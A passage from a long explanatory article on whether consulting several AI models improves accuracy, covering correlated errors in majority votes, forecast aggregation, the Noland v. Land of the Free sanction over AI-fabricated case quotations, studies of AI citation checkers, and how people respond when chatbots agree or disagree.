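For example, three models might each be right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.25 and a 50% chance that an error is the common wrong answer. Then k is 3 and (1−a)k is 0.6. The first model is wrong 0.6/3 = 20% of the time. If it is wrong, the second is wrong 1.6/4 = 40% of the time, and if both are wrong, the third is wrong 2.6/5 = 52% of the time. All three are therefore wrong on about 4.2% of questions. When they are, the chance that they all give the common wrong answer is 0.5³, or one in eight, so the floor is about 0.5%. If the models' errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 0.8% of questions and the floor would be 0.1%.

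Under the same error model, all three language models are right on about 60% of questions, so fewer than 1% of their unanimous answers are wrong. If a question has only one possible wrong answer, as a yes-or-no question does, s is 1 and the floor rises to 4.2%. About 6.5% of the unanimous answers are then wrong, even though the models are just as accurate and their errors just as correlated.

To calculate a joint failure rate from the correlation between pairs, the formula assumes that difficulty across questions follows a beta distribution. It needs such an assumption because Chen proved that pairwise correlation doesn't determine the joint rate in general. If a few questions are too hard for every model, the true floor can be higher than the formula predicts. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of mathematics problems, the formula gave 0.5%, but the four models' actual floor was 4.0%. The formula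 can also overestimate the floor. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question, it gave 41% against an actual 14.3%, because wrong answers clustered on several popular options instead of one. A refined version that allows for several common wrong answers was off by an average of 0.9 points across seven benchmarks.

Unanimous agreement among models is a much more reliable sign of a correct answer in some subjects than in others. On MATH-500, Liu's four models all agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, they all agreed on only 26 of the 198 questions, and six of those answers were marked wrong.

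Liu examined all six. On two, the models' answers were right but in a form the grader had rejected. On another, all four models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, the usual unit, while the answer key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram. The models had followed the same convention, so a fifth model might well have done so too. Although Liu describes GPQA as multiple choice, these answers are numbers and phrases, so the questions were apparently asked without options. Grading problems may also have inflated the number of shared errors behind the MMLU-Pro floor, since the four models' majority was right on only 46% of those questions, while Chen's best model scored 85% on a sample from the same benchmark.

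### The best model or an average one

The next table compares the majority answer of Liu's four models with the most common answer from repeated sampling of two of them.

| Benchmark | Majority of four models | Qwen3-235B, repeated | DeepSeek-V3.2, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 65.4% | 72.1% |
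| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 43.8% | 42.5% |

When DeepSeek replaces Qwen as the baseline, the majority's lead on AIME 2024 falls from ten problems to two. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek alone beats the majority by three problems. On the other five benchmarks, the majority leads the better of the two models by at most 3.6 points.

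DeepSeek may not have been the best member. On AIME 2024, removing either Qwen or DeepSeek from the panel raised the majority's score from 70% to 77%, while removing Claude or Kimi lowered it, which suggests that Claude and Kimi were stronger. Liu directly compares the combined answer with the best member on 164 programming tasks. The combined answer passed the tests 90.9% of the time, and the best member 93.3%. Liu concedes that the vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability, but points out that users rarely know in advance which member is strongest.

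The studies agree more closely when they use the same baseline. Chen took six models with accuracies from 74% to 86.5% on MMLU-Pro and compared votes among different models with votes among repeated answers from the best model. With three answers per vote, combining different models was more accurate by 2.7 points on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 data splits that Chen tried. The gain is much smaller than Liu's on AIME 2024 but similar to Liu's on GPQA. A similar test on MATH-500 gave a gain of 2.0 points that was not statistically significant.

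When Chen instead formed every possible trio from the 15 models, the vote scored on average 10 points lower than the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points lower on the easier mix. In trios of unequal ability, the weaker members could outvote a strong one.

Carefully chosen groups can do a little better than the best model, but researchers often choose them after seeing the scores. In the medical test, Nananukul and Kejriwal found that a vote among all twelve models cost ten times as much as the best single model and scored 88.0%, compared with 88.3%. The best of all possible smaller groups scored 89.4%. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering questions, the best group of five scored 92.5% and the best single model 90.0%. Both studies picked the best group using the same questions they scored it on, so these gains are upper limits.

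Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, avoided this problem by using unrelated chat replies to choose varied groups of five from a pool of 38 models. They rated two models as more different when a file-compression program did worse at compressing their replies together, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. When three of the five models had to agree, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

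### When two models should outvote a third

If a vote among three models defaults to the best model's answer when all three disagree, the result differs from that answer only when the other two agree on a different one. Voting therefore helps if the other two are right more often than the best model in those cases.

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote. The best model is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two weaker models correct the best one's errors on 0.10 × 0.75² of the questions, or 5.6%. They outvote its correct answers on 0.90 × 0.25², which is also 5.6%, so the vote gains nothing over the best model alone. If the weaker models were each right 85% of the time, the vote would gain about 5 percentage points.

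Voting also helps more when models that are wrong tend to give different wrong answers. If the weaker models are still 75% accurate but give the same answer only a quarter of the time when both are wrong, they wrongly overrule the best model on 1.4% of questions and correct it on 5.6%, a gain of about 4 points. This favours voting in mathematics, where many wrong answers are possible, over voting on yes-or-no questions, which have only one.

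Correlated errors usually reduce the gain from combining models. If the weaker models fail on the same questions as the best one, they seldom correct it, which can cancel the benefit of scattered answers. Voting therefore helps most among models of similar ability that make different mistakes, on questions where their wrong answers vary widely. It helps least when one model is clearly better than the rest or when all of them have learned the same falsehood.

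Even where voting adds little accuracy, disagreement can show which questions are worth checking further. Liu asked two models first and consulted all four only if those two disagreed. On MATH-500, this was as accurate as always asking four, but needed an average of 2.2 answers per problem. Chen had a single cheap model, GPT-5 nano, answer each question five times, then passed the questions with inconsistent answers to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This gave an accuracy 11.4 points higher than passing on the same number of questions at random.

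### Probabilities instead of answers

A forecast such as "a 70% chance" isn't simply right or wrong, so the limit set by the co-failure rate doesn't apply directly. Averaging several forecasts may help if one model's overestimates cancel another's underestimates, but the highly correlated errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggest this will happen less often than one might hope.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that statements about future events would come true. The statements came from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on such events. The fairest test used 94 statements whose outcomes became known after all the models' training data ended. The models answered without web search.

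Douven compared simple ways of combining the forecasts, such as averaging, with a small neural network and a weighted combination (logistic regression), both trained on 160 earlier questions. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Brier score | Chance of rating a true statement above a false one |
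|---|---|---|
| Simple average of 15 models | 0.313 | 50% |
| Trained neural network | 0.264 | 66% |
| Trained weighted combination | 0.241 | 63% |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.250 | 50% |

Only the weighted combination did better than answering 50% to everything, and only slightly. The simple average and the neural network did worse. Both trained methods beat all 15 individual models, so every model scored worse than 0.264 and also did worse than answering 50%.

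Douven attributes the benefit of training to differences between the models' errors. The weighted combination gave more weight to models whose errors were less like the others', but almost no extra weight to more accurate models. Nine models had negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the combined forecast. A model that is often wrong, but in different ways from the others, can improve such a combination even though it would make a simple average worse.

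Another part of the benefit probably comes from more cautious forecasts. Douven found a simple formula that approximates the neural network using only the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's. It scored 0.243, although Douven had also used about half of the 94 questions to find it. The formula can never give a probability below 27% or above 73%. Staying near 50% avoids the heavy penalties for confident mistakes and would by itself account for most of the improvement over the simple average. It can't account for all of it, because the trained methods also distinguished true statements from false ones better than chance, which the simple average did not.

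People on the prediction market did much better. On the first 208 questions Douven collected, the models' average had a Brier score of 0.266. The market prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, scored 0.132, even though some of the models may have seen the outcomes of many of these questions in training. The traders could look up new information and react to one another's bets, while each model gave a single forecast from what it had learned.

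## A court brief checked by several chatbots: Noland v. Land of the Free

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided on 12 September 2025, a lawyer had used one chatbot to improve his text and others to check it. His client, a leasing agent named Sylvia Noland, had sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties in an ordinary employment dispute over unpaid wages and commissions, lost without a trial and appealed. The Court of Appeal published its opinion as a warning because 21 of the 23 case quotations in the lawyer's opening brief were false.

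### What the court found

The opinion, which the transport association APTA reprints in *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025), describes three kinds of error. Most of the cited cases were real, but the quoted words did not appear in them. The brief quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", but the decision contains neither "frivolous" nor "tactics". Other real cases had nothing to do with the point the brief cited them for. The brief cited *Schimmel v. Levin* as explaining a rule on summary judgment, a subject the decision never mentions. A few cases, apparently including *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*, did not exist.

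The lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, told the court that he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and then run them through other AI platforms to check for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. He said he hadn't known that AI invents sources. The court accepted this, but noted that the press and the State Bar had been warning about the problem since 2023. It fined him $10,000 and sent its opinion to the State Bar. It also rejected Noland's arguments on their merits, so the false citations did not decide her appeal.

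The court said that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". Quoting a federal decision from Florida, it added that lawyers "cannot delegate that role to AI". This applies to chatbots used to check a brief as well as to the one that wrote it.

The opposing lawyers don't seem to have noticed the false quotations until the court raised them, which is one reason they received none of the $10,000.

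### What the record shows about the check

The court listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as examples of the systems Mostafavi relied on, but did not say which of them did the checking. Mixon (2025), in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, says Claude, Gemini and Grok did. This is the natural reading, since ChatGPT did the rewriting, but the court introduced its list with "such as", so Mostafavi may have used other systems too.

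Mixon, a managing attorney at the Court of Appeal who wrote in a personal capacity, also claims that the systems "amplified each other's fabrications" and that none had any mechanism to detect a false citation. The opinion doesn't establish either claim. It shows that the brief Mostafavi filed contained 21 false quotations, but it includes none of his prompts or the chatbots' replies.

Several other explanations fit these facts. The checkers may have taken "errors" to mean grammar and style and ignored the citations. One of them may have given a warning that Mostafavi missed because he didn't read the final text. They may have caught some false quotations and overlooked the rest. If they returned rewritten text, they may even have added new false quotations, which would best fit the word "amplified".

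The case also cannot show how often such checks fail, because courts do not hear about the times when a second chatbot catches every false citation and the lawyer removes them.

### Judging citations from memory

The opinion doesn't say whether the checkers could search the web or a legal database. Without search, they would have had to judge the citations from memory. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well models do this with references to computer science papers. They gave twelve models from seven developers a mixture of real and false references. They had made most of the false ones by altering real references or having a model invent new ones. The table shows six of the twelve models.

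| Model, without lookups | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% |

Mixon's claim that a chatbot cannot detect a well-formatted invented citation is therefore too strong, at least for these newer models and for scholarly references. But approval from Gemini 2.5 Pro would have meant little, because it passed more than half of the false references. An objection from DeepSeek would also have meant little, because it flagged most of the real ones. False alarms matter more when few references are false. If 2% are false, which *HALLMARK* describes as realistic for conference papers, only about one in ten of Sonnet's flags would be correct, and about one in 40 of DeepSeek's.

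A second checker would probably miss many of the same fabricated citations, because almost every model had the most trouble with titles that differed from a real one by a word or two and with real papers credited to the wrong authors. In a small pilot reported in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged nine of ten non-existent references and missed one whose title was much like a real paper's.

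Some models also treated unfamiliar papers as fake. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the real references in the main test, but 76% in a set of papers from 2024 and 2025. Rewording the request also changed the same model's rate of false alarms by 10 to 37 percentage points. So asking a model to "check for errors" may produce a very different result from asking "does each of these cases exist?"

### Giving the checker a database

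In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) report the experiment closest to Mostafavi's situation (this is not the Liu of the jury study). They inserted errors into half of 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs that lawyers had filed before ChatGPT existed. They added 300 short, mostly wrong statements by language models about what a court had decided. Models then looked for the errors in 390 of these texts, either unaided or with access to the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions.

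GPT-5 found 58% of the errors unaided and 84% with lookups, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found 44% and 67%. But even with lookups, only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged were wrong, and for Gemini that share fell from 25% unaided to 17%. One reason is that CourtListener is incomplete, and its lookup could not find 132 genuine citations in the test. Gemini flagged 66% of these as false, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, flagged 11%. Across the whole test, 76% of the passages Claude Code flagged were wrong, but it found only 63% of the errors.

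| Error, with lookups allowed | GPT-5 found | Gemini 2.5 Flash found | Claude Code found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| The quotation is altered | 95% | 79% | 72% |
| The case does not support the point | 83% | 60% | 66% |

Most of the errors in *Noland* were false quotations from real cases. The altered quotations in the experiment differed from the originals by a word or two, whereas Mostafavi's brief quoted whole sentences on subjects that the cases never discuss. A system that opens the opinions should catch the brief's false quotations more easily. GPT-5 came out only weeks before the ruling, so his checkers were almost certainly older models, but the experiment's result suggests that access to the cases could have made a large difference.

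Page references were much harder to check, partly because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. GPT-5 found only 53% of the wrong page references. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) likewise found that models accept citations to the right case but the wrong page.

GPT-5 also needed many steps to search. The excerpts typically had two citations, yet it averaged 15 steps on each excerpt and reached its limit of 30 on almost a third of them. A full brief could easily exhaust such a limit. However, GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes that the original human authors had made.

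Results also depend on how a system combines the model and the database. When GPT-5.1 could query three databases in *HALLMARK*, it caught 97% of the false references instead of 84%, but its false alarm rate rose from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database didn't have it. The team got better results when a conventional program checked the databases first and passed only the unresolved references to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This combination caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged under 4% of the real ones. If 2% of references were false, about one flag in three would be right. The team developed the program alongside the test, so these results are a best case.

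### Finding the same source independently

A chatbot reviewing a brief is given citations that already look right, whereas one asked for references has to produce them. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four academic fields and searched for them in three scholarly databases. The share of invented references ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When at least three models named the same work, it was real 96% of the time, compared with about 17% for works that only one model named.

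This works because models rarely invent the same reference. Two models would have to arrive at the same title, authors, journal and year by accident, whereas several could wrongly agree that a seahorse emoji exists just by answering yes. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found a fabrication rate of 55%, but the invented references generally differed from the false ones already circulating in published papers.

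Mostafavi might therefore have learned more by asking Claude, Gemini and Grok which cases supported each argument, without showing them his brief. If none of them had named *Schimmel*, he would have had a reason to look it up. But the models might also fail to name a genuine case that few people cite, since they tend to name well-known works. Half of the real references from GPT-5-mini had more than 1,000 citations. Even if all three models named the same case, a quotation from it could still be inaccurate. Naser studied scholarly references and did not compare this method with showing models a finished citation, so its advantage for legal work is plausible but untested.

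### Opening the case itself

Comparing a citation with the court's own text doesn't depend on what any model has learned. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains which check catches which mistake. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener. CourtListener's free tools can show that a case exists by matching its citation against the more than 18 million citations in its records.

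That check alone would not have caught every problem in Mostafavi's brief. It would have confirmed that *Schimmel* is a real case, but he would have had to read the case to discover that it was irrelevant. The check might have been inconclusive for *Goldstine*, because the brief identified that case by a number from Westlaw, a commercial database, and CourtListener cannot resolve many of those numbers. To expose the false quotation from *Heckert*, he would have needed to search the decision for the word "frivolous", which takes seconds. Lawyers use a separate index, called a citator, to check whether a later court has overturned a case.

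An AI assistant can do some of this work, and the Free Law Project offers a connector that lets several assistants search CourtListener. But an assistant's account of a case can be wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. It is safer for the reader to have the assistant find the passage and then read it in the original.

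### More than 2,300 cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve lawyers.

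The number of cases may be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools and does not consider the problem major. Some of the decline may disappear as he adds more cases. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, over 200 more than the database listed at the end of 2025. The database also omits false citations that no court noticed.

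Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in the models themselves up to late 2025. They gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default ChatGPT models. The best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, invented or misidentified 1.2% of the cases it cited, while GPT-5.1 invented or misidentified 6.6%. They didn't test 2026 models, so Charlotin may be right about those.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't easily show how often lawyers repeat Mostafavi's method. It records who used AI, which tool they used, what the tool fabricated and the penalty, but has no separate column for how anyone checked the filing.

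*Commit or Abstain?* describes later developments, but these concern unverified AI output in general, not one AI system checking another. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and accounts of rulings are not fabricated. Under that proposal, as under *Noland*, the signer would remain responsible even if several chatbots had approved the filing.

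## What people do when chatbots agree or disagree

The value of a second chatbot also depends on what the user does with its answer. The lawyer in *Noland* ran his brief through several chatbots and filed it without reading it. Experiments with people who do read the answers have found that they follow the models more when the models agree, whether or not the models are right.

### Conflicting passages about Nobel Prizes

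One early experiment used a single question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) put it to 252 English speakers in the US and Britain. Each person answered, read one to three short passages from an AI assistant, and then answered three questions about them. The passages were edited versions of ChatGPT's replies. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants could not look anything up.

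People who read conflicting passages rated the assistant's abilities lower than did people whose passages agreed. Both groups understood the material about equally well on average. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were right, conflict was associated with better comprehension, but only among people who read two passages rather than three. Some participants wrote that the conflict had made them stop and think. However, when two passages conflicted, one was always right and the other wrong, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of noticing a conflict from that of having seen the right answer.

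The counts of people who changed their minds are easier to interpret. Of those who began with the right answer, 18 of 19 abandoned it after reading only wrong passages, compared with 11 of 16 when one passage in three was right. Of those who began with a wrong answer, 36 of 38 corrected it when every passage was right, compared with 27 of 38 when one in three was wrong. The groups are small, but the results suggest that dissent makes people less willing to follow a majority, whether it is right or wrong. Some people who noticed a conflict chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that matched what they already believed.

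### Three advisers or five

All of those passages came from one model. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 Japanese-speaking participants one, three or five separate AI advisers. Each person made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. For each case, they made an initial prediction, read each adviser's prediction and reasons, and then made a final prediction.

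The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of tests, rather than chatbots. GPT-4o put their reasons into ordinary sentences. Each adviser was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, though not the same 35. Tsuchiya and Baba could therefore change the number of advisers without changing their average accuracy.

Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time. On the income task, people with three advisers reached 73.7%, against 70.6% for people with one. On the dating task, the typical person scored 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. Copying any one of the three advisers would have guaranteed 70%. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

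Agreement among the advisers affected people's behaviour much more than the number of advisers did. The table covers only cases in which people had three advisers and their first prediction differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a right majority: 3–0 | 2–1 | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: 3–0 | 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
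| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

As in the Nobel experiment, a single dissenter made people more likely to reject the majority's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People were most willing to follow the advisers on income, perhaps because they expected a machine to be good at that task. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that people relied more on their own judgment about reoffending because the stakes were high, and that many people distrust algorithms on matters like dating.

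Agreement among advisers also affected people's confidence. On the income task, unanimous advice from three advisers raised average confidence from 3.90 to 4.41 on a scale from 0 to 6, while divided advice lowered it from 3.47 to 3.26. With five advisers, a 4–1 split improved people's accuracy on all three tasks and left their confidence roughly unchanged. A 3–2 split did not improve accuracy on any task, and it lowered confidence on the income task from 3.79 to 3.17. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, although a 3–2 majority may also have been less reliable.

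In a further test with 88 new participants, three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly affect accuracy or how much people followed the advice.

### Agreement that carries no information

Following a unanimous panel made sense in that experiment, because the advisers were more often right when they all agreed. By contrast, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that combined several kinds of input, or modalities, and held its accuracy at 75% whether the modalities agreed or conflicted. Participants still followed the advice more when the modalities agreed. Showing people the separate outputs also made them more likely to follow the advice, but should not be expected to help them recognise when it was wrong.

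Modalities in one system may share knowledge and errors, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than agreement between separately trained models. But users usually can't tell how much weaker. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also cites an earlier study in which a disagreeing second opinion made people rely less on an AI, whether or not the AI was right.

The order in which people see the answers may also matter. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) recorded people's opinions and confidence at five points as they interacted with several AI agents. When agreement spread gradually among the agents, people's confidence rose late and kept rising, ending about 0.77 standard deviations higher than in a condition built around a minority view. People also relied more on the agents' agreement when judging factual claims than when expressing preferences.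 Someone who asks one chatbot after another and keeps getting the same answer is in a similar position, but the study did not measure whether people ended up right.

Some of this influence may be social. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that several agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent, and that people felt more pressure to conform, especially when the agents disagreed with them. Some of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants also described repeated similar advice as pressure, while others said they had treated it as a vote. Users who count votes could learn to discount those from similar models, but knowing that the models are similar may not help much when a user feels outnumbered.

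Even one model repeating an answer can reassure people. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), a small study, some participants saw ten responses to the same question and took the consistency of the responses as a sign of accuracy. One said the ten outputs gave "a little bit more confirmation." Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy on difficult questions. GPT-4.1, for example, gave consistent but often wrong answers to science questions.

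### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

When two chatbots disagree, the user has to judge which answer is better, often from the text alone. The probability a language model assigns to an answer is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but chatbots don't normally display it.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models and people could tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. When a right answer and a wrong one were picked at random, the model's own probability was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the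 right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

People were also overconfident about the answers to multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models were right on only 50% to 55% of them, and participants had no way of knowing this. The selection can't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

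A second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Phrases such as "I am not sure" rightly lowered people's confidence. Longer explanations raised it, even though they did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. When two chatbots disagree, people could therefore favor the one that writes more, even if its answer is no more likely to be right.

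Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, hesitant when it was low and confident when it was high. In those cases, people's confidence was a better guide to whether the answer was right. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, perhaps because people who doubted the model's answer often didn't know a better one. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

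These figures suggest that when two chatbots give different answers and one is right, people would prefer the right one roughly six times in ten, if they judged the two answers as they judged answers in the first experiment. Reading both answers could make the choice easier, but Steyvers and colleagues showed only one at a time. The models are also old, and newer ones may express doubt more accurately.

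### Asking again and checking sources

The experiments above showed people extra answers or ratings, but in ordinary use people have to decide for themselves whether to check an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT in June 2024, then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts.

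In the first round, ChatGPT's first response was wrong 13 times, and participants accepted the wrong answer nine of those times. Their confidence in those nine answers averaged 6.15 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the right answers they accepted. The follow-up prompts changed only 3 of 47 answers, all from wrong to right, yet confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason participants gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

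Contradictions sometimes led people to check answers more carefully. ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla's first car came out in 2008, then changed the year to 2006. The participant asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. In a larger follow-up experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves.

Looking at sources seems to have helped more than asking again. Over both rounds, participants gave the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One person accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about a Go board, then found from a source that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong. People still submitted ChatGPT's wrong answer in 4 of the 30 cases where they looked at sources, and they rarely asked for sources until the suggested prompts reminded them to. Sixteen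 people are too few to estimate how common any of this is, and those who check sources may differ from those who don't.

### Products that combine rival models

Some companies now do the comparison for the user. Microsoft offers two versions of this in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes research reports. A Microsoft employee who posts as gauravanand (2026) described both in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*.

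In the version called Critique, one model does the research and writes a draft. Another model then checks the reliability of the sources, looks for gaps, requires a citation for every key claim and produces an improved report. According to Microsoft's product roadmap entry *Critique in Researcher* (2026), GPT writes the draft and Claude reviews it. The user receives a single report, so they may not be able to tell that the reviewer removed or corrected a claim.

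Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks that Perplexity and academic researchers published. Microsoft reports that Critique scored 7.0 points, or 13.88%, higher than the best system in the original DRACO paper, Perplexity's Deep Research running Claude Opus 4.6. That implies a score of about 57 for Critique and 50 for Deep Research. The test compares two whole products, which may differ in search tools and instructions as well as in the number of models they use.

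The comparison with Researcher running a single model is more informative. Critique scored 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 higher for presentation and 2.58 higher for factual accuracy, all statistically significant differences. But gauravanand reports no test in which a model reviewed a draft from its own family. Such a review might have produced much of the same gain, so these results don't show that the reviewer has to come from a rival company.

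GPT-5.2 graded the reports, and GPT judges have tended to give higher scores to text from GPT models. A Claude model may have revised the final text, so it is hard to say whether this bias raised or lowered Critique's score.

Microsoft's other version, Model Council, gives the same question to a GPT model and a Claude model, each of which writes a full report. A judge model then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each one adds. Microsoft tells users they can choose or combine the reports "with higher confidence." The experiments suggest that agreement will raise users' confidence even if it is no evidence that the reports are correct.

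Perplexity launched a feature with the same name, Model Council, in February 2026. According to the trade publication CIOL, it sends a question to three models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. Another model then resolves conflicts where it can and writes one answer that shows where the three agreed and differed. *Perplexity Launches "Model Council" to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* reports that only Max plan subscribers could use the feature at launch.

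Perplexity's design therefore falls between Microsoft's two. Users don't have to read three answers, but they depend on the merging model to identify every important difference and describe it fairly. Nobody outside the two companies seems to have published a test of whether any of these features leaves users better informed.

### Showing the disagreement or merging it

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, argues in a blog series that systems with several models should preserve meaningful disagreement, because agreement often reflects shared blind spots. The experiments only partly support this. When people see models disagree, they rely on the models less, which helps when the models are wrong but hurts when they are right.

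The income task illustrates the trade-off. Suppose someone's first answer differs from the majority's on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the majority is right on 70 of them. If that person reacted as participants did to unanimous advice, they would end up with about 69 right answers, compared with 50 if they reacted as participants did to a 2–1 split. If the majority were right on only 30 questions, the same reactions would give about 42 right answers with unanimous advice and 56 with a split. Making dissent more visible would therefore help on questions that mislead most models and hurt on questions that most models can answer.

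Merging answers has an advantage for people who can't judge them. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which a simple average or majority vote usually beat people's own choices among several pieces of advice. But with only two models, the merged answer depends on the judgement of the model that combines the answers. If that model shares an error with one of the two, it may remove the correct answer before the user sees it.

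The strongest argument for showing disagreement is that it could prompt people to open a court opinion or an official web page that settles the matter. The experiments with several answers provide little evidence about whether it does, because they tested how well people weigh conflicting advice. Lee and colleagues did not let participants search, and Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had no source where they could look up whether a particular defendant had reoffended. Researchers could test whether disagreement leads people to better evidence by giving some people a merged answer and others the separate answers of current chatbots, letting everyone search, and counting how many in each group end up right.
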